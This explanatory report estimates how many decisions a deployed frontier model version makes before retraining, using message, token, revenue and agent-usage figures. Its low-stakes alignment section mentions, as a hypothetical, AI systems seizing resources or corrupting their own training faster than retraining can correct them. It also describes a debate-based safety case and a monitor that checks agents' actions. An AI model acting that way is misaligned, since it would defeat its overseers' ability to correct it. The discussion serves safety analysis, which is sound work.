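# How many decisions one frontier AI model version makes before it is replaced

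## What is being counted, and why the number matters

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. When training ends, the developer copies the weights onto many servers, and every copy uses the same weights until the developer replaces them. A model version is one such fixed set of weights while it serves users. A popular version holds a great many conversations at once, and it also edits files, runs programs and sends messages on people's behalf.

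Usage figures allow a rough estimate of how many decisions a model version makes before it is replaced. The number matters in particular for one argument about AI safety, which holds that a developer can tolerate some mistakes in a deployed model if retraining comes before they add up to serious damage. For this argument, the delay before retraining should be measured in decisions rather than days, because a model with a hundred million users makes far more decisions in a week than a model with a hundred users.

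### Versions and product names

A developer could in principle adjust a model's weights after every conversation, but providers update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of how these models work. One reason is certification, which *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a proposal for letting released models keep learning, identifies as the main obstacle. Each version accumulates a benchmark report, integration tests, a red-team review (a test in which people try to make the model misbehave) and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in service once the weights change.

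Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises its customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID will refer to the same set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and that an updated model will get a new ID. The promise does not cover the systems around the weights, such as the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into text. Anthropic warns that changes to these systems occasionally produce small differences in behaviour, so a customer can notice a change even when the version is the same.

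The model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers programmers a name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the name was moved to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An application that called "chat-latest" throughout those five months used four snapshots, and so presumably four sets of weights, without a change to its own code. A count of decisions per version therefore has to be based on the weights rather than the name.

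### What counts as one decision

The smallest candidate is the token, the piece of text in which models read and write. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model produces its output token by token, so each token is a choice in a technical sense. Tokens measure volume well, but they are a poor unit of decision because it is hard to say what good or harm a single comma did, and because token totals also change for reasons unrelated to how much the model decides. Reasoning models write hidden working before they answer, and OpenAI counts that working as output, so a model that deliberates for longer has a higher token count for the same number of answers.

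The next unit is the response, which is whatever the model returns to one request. This is the natural unit for an ordinary chat, because each reply is right or wrong, helpful or harmful.

Decisions are harder to count when the model works as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The model searches the code for the function that prints dates, opens three files, runs the tests and sees one fail. It edits a line, runs the tests again, finds that the edit has broken something else, and keeps reading and editing files until the tests pass. After each action, the software around the model sends it a new request with the result attached, and the model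 responds with the next action. The person types one sentence at the start and reads one short summary at the end. This is one decision if we count tasks, perhaps thirty if we count tool calls, about as many if we count responses, and many thousands if we count tokens.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session has about four turns. Each user prompt leads to around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and about 2,400 words of output. At those rates, a four-prompt session produces about 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words.

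*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. It covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have them logged. The sessions contain 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or just under nine calls per prompt, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But the sessions are much longer, averaging about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls. Part of the gap may arise because a few very long sessions raise the average without changing the typical session, and part because the developers are, by the paper's description, early adopters. The check is also not fully independent, since roughly 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Still, the number of tool calls per prompt looks fairly consistent, at least for coding, while the amount of work in "one session" or "one task" can vary enormously.

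Even a sturdy count can change. Anthropic (2025) found that when its own staff used Claude Code, the number of actions the tool took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months.

There are two arguments for using the tool call as the unit for agents. The first is practical. Anthropic studied agents built by its customers at the level of single tool calls because it had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. The second is that a tool call is where the model acts on something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or sending an email. But counting actions separately hides how they combine, since ten calls that each look harmless can make up one harmful task.

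Counting responses can undercount decisions, because one response can contain many. OpenAI's Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers and became generally available in October 2026, accepts up to 400 questions per request. A business that used it to sort refund claims could get 400 separate judgements from what a server log records as a single request.

"Decision" can also be defined more strictly. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions, whoever made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). By this definition, a tool call that lists a folder's contents may involve no meaningful decision, while a single edit may involve several. This is probably closer to what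 people ordinarily mean by a decision, but it requires a second model to read every transcript, whereas responses and tool calls can be counted directly from a log. A count of outputs is the workable substitute, though it means little unless the unit is stated.

### The low-stakes condition

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people actually want of them. In "Low-stakes alignment" (2021), Paul Christiano proposed first solving this problem for low-stakes situations, which he defined as those where "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is demanding because, among other things, AI systems must be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training faster than retraining can change their behaviour.

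If the stakes are low, the developer does not have to foresee the rare input, never seen in training, on which the model does something terrible. When users bring something new, the model handles it badly for a while, but this does little harm before the developer trains on those cases. The remaining problem, which Christiano wanted to isolate, is finding an objective good enough to train on. He pointed out that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a world in which every large change has to happen in thousands of small steps could still go badly wrong if humans do not understand the steps.

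The formal version needs three quantities.

- T is the total number of decisions in the whole sequence, across all the retrained models.
- k, the latency, is the delay before experience can have an effect: the developer can train on everything up to decision t before the model has to make decision t + k. It is a number of decisions.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho), the stakes bound, is the largest difference in expected value between any two outputs the model could give at any single step, on the supposition that it behaves well at every later step. The supposition keeps the harm of one bad decision separate from the harm of the next.

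Christiano's target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. Here ρ is the worst that one decision can do, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The O means the shortfall can be at most some unspecified constant times ρk√T.

This shortfall is called regret, a term from online learning, which studies programs that learn while making decisions. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) defines regret as the total loss a decision maker has incurred minus the loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Christiano instead compares the deployed models with an aligned model that makes the same decisions. The square root matters because it grows more slowly than T. With k and ρ held fixed, going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies T by 100 but the permitted regret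 by only 10, so the average regret per decision falls to a tenth. Hazan therefore treats regret that grows more slowly than T as the sign of a good algorithm, because the algorithm ends up doing as well as the benchmark on average.

Hazan's framework also requires the losses to have a limit, since otherwise the first one could be so large that nothing afterwards makes up for it. In Christiano's version ρ is that limit. (The standard proof covers only convex losses, a well-behaved class to which the losses of neural networks do not belong, so for real models he offers the bound as a reasonable expectation.)

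He describes the product ρk as "the total damage that can be done by ML systems before retraining". The bound is informative only when that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in a detailed outline of how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant inside an AI company is safe. The model works in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after a fixed period, for example 12 hours. AI systems debate every action, and the developers retrain the model every k steps. In that setting the developers choose k, and they keep ρ low by cutting the model off from the outside world. With a public model, nobody sets k directly, because it depends on how popular the model is and how long it stays in service.

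### From usage figures to k

The number of decisions a version makes is a product of three things:

decisions per version = requests per day × traffic share × days in service

Requests per day is the provider's total, traffic share is the fraction of those requests that the version answers, and days in service is the number of days it carries substantial traffic. Multiplying the three gives a number of responses, since each request returns one response. Counting tool calls instead requires replacing requests per day with tool calls per day.

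A hypothetical provider receives 100 million requests a day, and one model version answers a quarter of them for 120 days, giving 3 billion responses. If the worst possible response is one cent worse than the best, then ρ is one cent. With k equal to all 3 billion responses, ρk is $30 million.

The product is a natural first estimate of k because a version's weights stay fixed while it is deployed. Anything the developer learns from the version's first response can only affect the weights of the next version, which takes over after the old one has made all its decisions.

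The true figure could be higher, because a new version's training data stops some time before release and may miss the old version's most recent decisions. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information up to July 2025, and its model ID carries the date 29 September 2025. The gap is about two months, although user feedback could enter at a later stage of training than public text. With a 60-day gap at the invented provider, a response given just after the cutoff can't be used in training until the version after next. That version is released 180 days later, after another 4.5 billion responses, if each version gets the same traffic.

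The damage could also be far lower, since developers can correct some faults without waiting for a new version, for instance by changing a safety classifier. If the hypothetical provider fixed a fault in three days, the version would have given 75 million responses by then, and the damage by the same calculation would be at most 750,000 dollars.

Both k and ρ must use the same unit, so the choice between responses and tasks matters here too. Suppose the 3 billion responses make up 100 million agent tasks of 30 responses each. If every response can do one cent of harm and the harms add up, a task can do 30 cents of harm, and ρk is still $30 million. But some harm can happen only once per task. For example, an agent can delete a given file only once. The worst task is then no worse than the worst response, and ρk drops to $1 million if we count tasks.

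## Messages and tokens that the large services report

OpenAI and Google publish many usage figures, but not the number of requests their models answer per day, which is the first term in the formula. OpenAI reports the number of messages people send to ChatGPT. For its API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to call its models, it reports tokens. Google reports tokens for its API and for all its products combined. One message is roughly one request, but converting tokens to requests requires assuming an average number of tokens per request, and plausible assumptions give estimates that differ by up to a factor of twenty.

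### Messages to ChatGPT

ChatGPT handled about 1 billion queries a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by July 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. OpenAI (2025) published the later figure on 22 July 2025 and reported that over 330 million of those daily queries, about 13%, came from the United States.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of real conversations by a team from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, reports 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the same figure for mid-2025, from more than 700 million weekly users. The agreement adds little confidence in the total because both numbers come from OpenAI's records.

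OpenAI also studies usage through samples, which are less helpful for estimating a total. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled 0.1% of the users who had opened accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. The sample left out banned users, users under 18, and people who sent nothing in the 28 days after signing up. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, assigned the messages to 53 kinds of use. Such a sample is good for measuring how habits change, but multiplying its message count by 1,000 would give too low a total even for those months' sign-ups, because some of the excluded people also send messages that the model answers. OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at 2.5 billion, so it is unclear whether that count has similar gaps.

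Each message normally gets one visible reply, so the message count is a reasonable estimate of the number of responses. It is probably a little low, because answering a single message may take several requests to the model when ChatGPT searches the web or runs code before it replies.

OpenAI seems not to have published a daily message count since July 2025. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a list that its publisher updates continuously, still gives 2.5 billion as the latest official figure, even though it also records that ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026. The number of users has kept growing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it at 1.2 billion a week on 29 September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). If each weekly user still sent as many messages as in mid-2025, the calculation would be:

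2.5 billion × (1.2 billion ÷ 700 million) ≈ 4.3 billion messages a day

(OpenAI's July 2025 announcement speaks of "over 500 million" users, which would give 6 billion messages. That looks like an older number that the company reused.)

We can test the method on the earlier period. Panto, a software vendor that collects these statistics, lists 300 million weekly users for December 2024 and 700 million for July 2025. Scaling December's 1 billion messages by that growth gives 2.3 billion for July, fairly close to the "more than 2.5 billion" that OpenAI reported. Messages per user rose by less than a tenth while the number of users more than doubled.

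It may work less well for 2026. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If every user had been new in mid-2025 and had been around for six months by late 2026, 4.3 billion would become 6.4 billion. Both populations mixed old and new users, so the effect should be smaller. The number of paying subscribers, who presumably write more than free users, also rose from 50 million to over 100 million in less than ten months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian trade outlet Sostav (2026).

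Google's experience suggests that use per person can change much faster. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026* (2026) that daily requests to the Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in a year, while monthly users had grown from 400 million to over 900 million. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. Gemini started from a smaller base, so ChatGPT's use per person may not have grown as fast, but 4.3 billion is more likely too low than too high.

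### Tokens on the APIs and across Google

OpenAI reports its API traffic in tokens per minute. It gave a figure of 6 billion on the page for its DevDay developer conference (OpenAI, 2025) and more than 15 billion in a funding announcement on 31 March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The page for the next DevDay has no token total, so the March figure seems to be the latest.

The 2023 figure is less certain. In a machine transcript of the 2025 keynote from Coconote, a note-taking app, Altman says the API was processing about 300 million tokens a minute in 2023. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, typed 200 million as he listened. The transcript preserves the full sentence, so 300 million is probably right, although the same transcript gives ChatGPT's weekly users as "more than 800 people", apparently omitting "million". Traffic grew twentyfold in two years if the 2023 figure was 300 million,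 or thirtyfold if it was 200 million.

Google reports one total for its model APIs and a wider one for what Pichai calls "our surfaces", apparently every Google product that runs a model. The API figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai's May 2026 keynote, and Pichai's remarks in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The table converts all the figures to daily totals, counting a month as 30 days.

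| Date | What the figure covers | Reported volume | Tokens a day (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ChatGPT: queries from users | 1 billion a day | – | Digital Trends |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT: messages from users, without the replies | over 2.5 billion a day | – | OpenAI |
| 2023 | OpenAI API: developers' traffic | about 300 million tokens a minute | 0.4 trillion | Coconote |
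| October 2025 | OpenAI API | 6 billion tokens a minute | 8.6 trillion | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | OpenAI API | over 15 billion tokens a minute | 21.6 trillion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Google API: customers' direct use | 7 billion tokens a minute | 10 trillion | Alphabet |
| First quarter of 2026 | Google API | 16 billion tokens a minute | 23 trillion | Pichai |
| May 2026 | Google API | about 19 billion tokens a minute | 27 trillion | Pichai |
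| July 2026 | Google API | about 22 billion tokens a minute | 32 trillion | Pichai |
| May 2024 | Google: all products | 9.7 trillion tokens a month | 0.3 trillion | Pichai |
| May 2025 | Google: all products | about 480 trillion tokens a month | 16 trillion | Pichai |
| May 2026 | Google: all products | over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | 107 trillion | Pichai |

OpenAI's two series do not seem to overlap, because the API figure covers what developers send through their own software and the ChatGPT figure covers messages people type into OpenAI's product. An estimate for a model version that serves both has to add the two.

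Google's totals probably overlap, so adding them would count API traffic twice. In May 2026 the API handled 27 trillion of the 107 trillion tokens a day, about a quarter. Google's own developers used more than 3 trillion a day through internal AI tools, up from half a trillion in March. That leaves roughly 70% for everything else, including the AI features in Search, where AI Overviews alone has over 2.5 billion monthly users. This traffic may be split among several models, some of them small, so the 107 trillion total is a poor basis for estimating what a single frontier version does. The API total is a better one, though it also mixes versions.

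The date of a traffic figure matters nearly as much as the figure itself, because traffic is growing quickly. Google's API traffic tripled in the nine months to July 2026, and OpenAI's grew two and a half times in under six. If a version was in service only for the quarter in which Google's traffic rose from 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute, applying the final rate to the whole quarter would overstate its work by about 16%, since the average was about 19 billion if growth was steady. The overstatement would be far larger for a version that served from October 2025 to July 2026.

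### What a token total contains

Pichai describes tokens as the units of data that Google's models "process", which suggests that the totals include both what the models read and what they write. Neither company reports the two separately.

Input tokens are everything the model reads for one request, such as the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, any attached files, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything it writes, including hidden reasoning.

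A model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so the software around it normally sends the whole conversation again each time. To avoid repeating the work, the provider can store the results of processing that history and reuse them, which is called caching. The repeated input tokens handled this way are called cached tokens. They cost the provider little, and customers usually pay much less for them than for other input tokens.

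Suppose, for example, that the agent fixing the invoice bug makes thirty requests. The first has 5,000 tokens of input, which include standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's one sentence. Each later request repeats the previous input and adds 1,000 tokens: 300 that the model just wrote and 700 of file contents or test results. (The 300 is realistic, since Anthropic's coding data works out to about 320 output tokens per action.) By the thirtieth request, the input is 34,000 tokens long.

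The thirty inputs total 585,000 tokens and the output adds 9,000, so the task uses 594,000 tokens, or 19,800 per request, although the whole exchange contains only about 34,000 tokens of distinct text.

Of the 585,000 input tokens, 551,000 are repeats that the provider could cache. If the provider left cached tokens out of its total, it would report 43,000 tokens for the same task, or about 1,400 per request. That would move this agent from the top of the range almost to the bottom. Neither OpenAI nor Google explains in its announcements whether its totals include cached tokens.

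### From tokens to requests

The conversion itself is a division:

requests per day = tokens per day ÷ tokens per request

A thousand tokens is enough for a short question with a few instructions and a short answer. Twenty thousand is about what the invoice agent uses, including cached tokens. The table applies both values, and one in between, to the most recent totals.

| Traffic | Requests a day at 1,000 tokens each | At 5,000 tokens | At 20,000 tokens |
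|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, March 2026 | 21.6 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Google API, July 2026 | 31.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 107 billion | 21 billion | 5.3 billion |

Even the lowest figure for either API is above a billion requests a day, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI's models make more decisions through the API or through ChatGPT. In March 2026 ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, which by the scaling method above means 3.2 billion messages a day. The API produced more responses than ChatGPT only if the average API request used fewer than about 6,700 tokens.

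The number of requests is total tokens divided by the average tokens per request. That average can be far below 20,000 even though agents use so many of the tokens, because a small share of requests can account for most of the total. Suppose 90% of requests use 1,000 tokens and 10% use 20,000. The large requests then account for 69% of all tokens, but the average is only 2,900. Dividing OpenAI's 21.6 trillion tokens a day by 2,900 gives 7.4 billion requests a day, while dividing by 20,000 gives 1.1 billion, almost seven times too few.

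Growth in tokens is a poor measure of growth in decisions. OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 to 15 billion tokens a minute between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of requests grew by 150% if their average length stayed the same, but by only 25% if it doubled because developers were moving from simple questions to agents. Comparing two model versions by tokens alone can therefore mislead, since a later version that handles more agent work may have a much higher token total for a similar number of responses.

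### A check against revenue

Customers pay for tokens, so revenue is a rough check on the totals. If the totals are about right, revenue divided by tokens should give a believable price per token.

In March 2026 OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month, and more than 40% of that, or more than $800 million, came from business customers. At 15 billion tokens a minute, the API processes 648 trillion tokens in 30 days. If all $800 million came from the API, customers would pay an average of about $1.23 per million tokens. The real average is probably lower, because business revenue presumably also includes companies' ChatGPT subscriptions.

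For comparison, Pichai said in a sales pitch during his keynote that top companies process about 1 trillion tokens a day, and that they would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of this work from other frontier models to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eighty percent of a trillion tokens a day is 292 trillion a year, so the saving is about $3.40 per million tokens. He also said that Flash costs less than half as much as comparable models. The saving is then more than half of the other models' price, so that price is between about $3.40 and $6.80 per million tokens.

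On these numbers, OpenAI's customers seem to pay about a sixth to a third of Google's implied price per token. At Google's implied prices, $800 million a month would buy only 2.7 to 5.4 billion tokens a minute, but OpenAI reports 15 billion.

Caching could explain the gap. Invented but plausible prices would be $5 per million tokens for new input, 50 cents for cached input and $25 for output. Output usually costs more than input. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens for GPT-5 Pro at launch, according to Willison. At the invented prices, the invoice agent's 34,000 new input tokens cost 17 cents, its 551,000 cached tokens about 28 cents, and its 9,000 output tokens about 23 cents. The whole task uses 594,000 tokens and costs 67 cents, or $1.13 per million. A short chat request with 700 tokens of input and 300 of output would cost about $11 per million.

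OpenAI's low average is roughly what we would expect if most of its API tokens were cached input from long agent sessions, and if its total included them. This is weak evidence for a large number of tokens per request, and therefore for the lower end of the request estimates. A small model at a tenth of these prices would also earn about $1.10 per million tokens from short requests, and developers use small models for a lot of routine work. Revenue gives us reason to think that 15 billion tokens a minute is not absurd, but we can't use it to determine whether the tokens belong to a few long requests or many short ones.

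Anthropic does not seem to publish a token total comparable to the other two, so its revenue is more useful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. The figure comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. At $3.40 per million tokens, that revenue would pay for 26 trillion tokens a day, or 18 billion a minute, which is between the rates for OpenAI's API in March and Google's in July.

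The price is the weakest part of this estimate. At $6.80 per million tokens, the same revenue pays for only 9 billion tokens a minute, while at OpenAI's $1.23 it pays for 51 billion. Subscriptions make the estimate less certain still, because subscribers pay the same fee however many tokens they use. If Anthropic's models process the middle figure of 26 trillion tokens a day, and each request uses 20,000, they would answer about 1.3 billion requests a day for paying customers. Shorter requests would raise that number, up to 26 billion at 1,000 tokens each.

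These figures are also averages over a half-year of fast growth. Revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year, or $126 million a day, which is 40% above the half-year average. If prices and the mix of work had stayed constant, requests would also have been 40% above their half-year average.

Dividing revenue by a price also misses unpaid requests. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the half-year, compared with $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. If free requests cost about as much to answer as paid ones, they could be up to a fifth of all user requests. These figures exclude Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is part of the at least $5.93 billion that the company spent on training, research and internal work. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that compute went to each.

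## Actions taken by agents

Message counts give a reasonable estimate of decisions in chat but not for agents, because one instruction to an agent can lead to a single action or several thousand. Most of the figures that companies publish about agents are counts of users rather than actions.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop of four steps:

1. The software around the model sends it a request containing the user's instruction, a list of available tools, and everything that has happened so far.
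2. The model responds with either a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, or a text for the user.
3. If the response is a tool call, the software checks whether the user has to approve it and then runs it.
4. The software adds the result to the history and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model writes text without calling a tool, the user interrupts, or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. The invoice agent went through the loop about thirty times. Nobody sets that number in advance. A lucky first guess might have cut it to eight, and a misleading test result might have added fifty.

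A simple loop like this one has about one response per tool call, or fewer when a model calls several tools in one response, for example to open three files.

A single user message can lead to thousands of tool calls when an agent starts other agents, called subagents, that each run their own loop. Suppose a company prints its invoices from 40 separate programs that all have the same bug, and a user asks an agent to fix it. If the main agent starts one subagent for each program and each subagent makes 30 tool calls, the total is 1,240 calls, with 40 to start the subagents and 1,200 made by them.

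Some agents run without any new message. If a company has an agent check its servers every five minutes, and each check takes five tool calls, the agent makes 1,440 calls a day while following an instruction that someone may have written months ago. Anthropic found this kind of traffic on its API, including agents that run regular health checks on computer systems, watch an inbox for urgent messages, or send meeting reminders.

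### What Anthropic measured

For the study, Anthropic analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. It could follow sessions from start to finish in Claude Code but not on the API.

Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If 50 coding tasks involve 100 calls each and 500 customer-service tasks involve four each, coding accounts for 5,000 of the 7,000 calls, or 71%, but only 9% of the tasks. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, and it is one for learning what most agents are used for. But the weighting is right for estimating decisions, because each action should count equally.

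Software engineering made up nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. An estimate based only on coding agents would therefore miss about half of the agent activity on Anthropic's API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, and some may have changed nothing in the real world. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were tests. A count of decisions should still include the simulated calls.

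Anthropic defines a turn as the time the agent works between one human input and the next. In the Claude Code data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

These long turns probably have little effect on the total. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long one adds only about 6% to the agent's working time. The number of users matters far more, and it doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic warns that duration is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does on its own. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and subagents can do several parts of a job at once, so a shorter turn can contain more actions.

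Other findings help explain why messages are becoming a worse guide to actions. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off entirely in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. On the API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Both API percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic's manual check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

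Some of the data, however, suggest that a long job may contain many human messages. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study does not give the number of tool calls per task, so the best figures are still those from coding sessions: roughly 10 calls per prompt, about 40 in a typical Claude Code session, and an average of 110 in the sessions collected for *SWE-chat*.

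### 30,000 agents at one company

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters).

To turn this into actions per day, we need to know how often an agent acts. One tool call every 10 to 30 seconds is a reasonable assumption for an agent that is busy. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the calculation is:

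30,000 agents × 86,400 seconds ÷ 30 seconds per call ≈ 86 million calls a day

30,000 agents × 86,400 seconds ÷ 10 seconds per call ≈ 259 million calls a day

The data on Claude Code gives this assumption some support. The agent takes an average of ten actions per turn. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but the average must be longer because a few turns are very long, so the agent acts less often than once every 4.5 seconds on average. If the average turn lasted three minutes, the agent would act every 18 seconds.

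But Anthropic released a number that allows a direct check of the assumed rate. Every action its agents take passes through a monitor that can block it, and Soni reports "more than a billion decisions" for August. A billion in 31 days is about 32 million a day. With 30,000 agents, that is about 1,075 a day each, or one every 80 seconds. At the assumed rate, the agents would have made between 2.7 and 8 billion calls that month.

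The billion is a minimum, so the true rate could be higher. But companies usually report the largest round number they have passed, so Anthropic would probably have said so if the total had passed 2 billion. A total between 1 and 2 billion means 32 to 65 million actions a day, or one action per agent every 40 to 80 seconds. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the billion as decisions that Anthropic "analysed", so there may have been others. Neither report defines "decision", but the monitor checks actions before they happen, so the word most likely means something close to a tool call.

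The slower rate is plausible for this kind of work. An agent may wait an hour for the result of an experiment, or wait for subagents to finish the work it gave them, and it presumably still counts as one of the 30,000 while it waits. The assumed 10 to 30 seconds may well be right for agents that are actively working but too fast once waiting agents are included.

For Anthropic's platform, 32 million a day is a better starting point than 86 to 259 million. Google's developers may generate more. They used 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, which would amount to 150 million requests a day at 20,000 tokens each.

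### A public coding agent

By OpenAI's count, its coding agent Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026, 1.6 million in early March and more than 5 million on 2 June. The February figure comes from 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, a Chinese financial news report that cites Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team. The March figure comes from Kahn (2026), *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, and the June figure from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

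Later figures aren't comparable because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for multi-step office tasks, on 9 July and then reported its users together with those of Codex. The combined number passed 8 million within days and had reached 10 million by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The latest figure, from late September, is over 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report from 新浪网. Some of those people use only ChatGPT Work, so the number who use Codex could be much smaller.

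Converting users to actions takes two more numbers:

tool calls per day = weekly users × tasks per user per week × tool calls per task ÷ 7

The table gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for Codex in late September 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 5 million | 15 million | 35 million |
| Tasks per user per week | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| Tool calls per task | 10 | 40 | 110 |
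| Tool calls per day | 14 million | 600 million | 11 billion |

The low estimate of users is the latest figure for Codex alone, and the high estimate assumes that everyone in the combined count uses Codex. The middle estimate is a guess, as are all three estimates of tasks per week. The three estimates of calls per task correspond to a single prompt, a typical Claude Code session, and an average *SWE-chat* session.

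The high estimate is almost certainly wrong. At 20,000 tokens per call, 11 billion calls would use 220 trillion tokens a day, about ten times the daily traffic on OpenAI's entire API in March 2026 and twice what all of Google's products processed per day in May. Each of its three high values is conceivable, but 35 million people can't all be heavy users. The low estimate combines pessimistic guesses in the same way, and it assumes that Codex gained no users in almost four months.

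The number of actions can also be estimated from the time people spend using the tool. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week. At one action every 80 seconds, the slowest rate consistent with the figures from its internal platform, 20 hours would produce 900 actions. If the 5 million people who used Codex in June did the same, they would have generated about 640 million actions a day. This is close to the middle estimate in the table, but it comes from fewer users who each do much more, so the agreement is partly luck. The 20 hours may include time when the agent is idle while its user reads or types. But OpenAI says that people increasingly run several Codex tasks at once, so an hour of use can include several hours of agent work.

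The commit, a saved set of changes to a program's code, is one agent action with a published count. Claude Code makes 2.6 million public commits a week on GitHub, the largest site for storing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is 4.5% of GitHub's public commits, which implies about 58 million public commits a week. GitHub handles 275 million commits a week altogether, so most are presumably private. If Claude Code has the same share of the private ones, it makes about 12 million commits a week in total.

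If each of those commits comes at the end of a session with 40 to 110 tool calls, Claude Code makes between 70 and 190 million calls a day. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out sessions where the user only asks questions about the code, sessions that fail, and sessions after which the user commits the changes by hand. Sessions with several commits would make the estimate too high, but I expect that to matter less than the omissions.

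These calculations suggest that a leading coding agent makes between about 100 million and 1 billion tool calls a day in mid to late 2026. The middle estimate of 600 million is about a seventh of the 4.3 billion daily messages estimated for ChatGPT, although the agent has little more than 1% as many users. At four prompts per task, those users would send only about 60 million prompts a day, so counting their messages would miss nine-tenths of the agent's actions.

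### Why agent counts are less certain than message counts

OpenAI has published a total for ChatGPT's messages, though it is more than a year old. For Codex it publishes the number of users instead, and the amount of work per user can change within days. In mid-July 2026 Sam Altman said that use of OpenAI's agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week, according to 董. The number of users had grown from 5 million in early June to 8 million, so it rose by at most 60% in that week, and use per person must have risen by more than half. OpenAI had just released a new model and reset everyone's usage limits.

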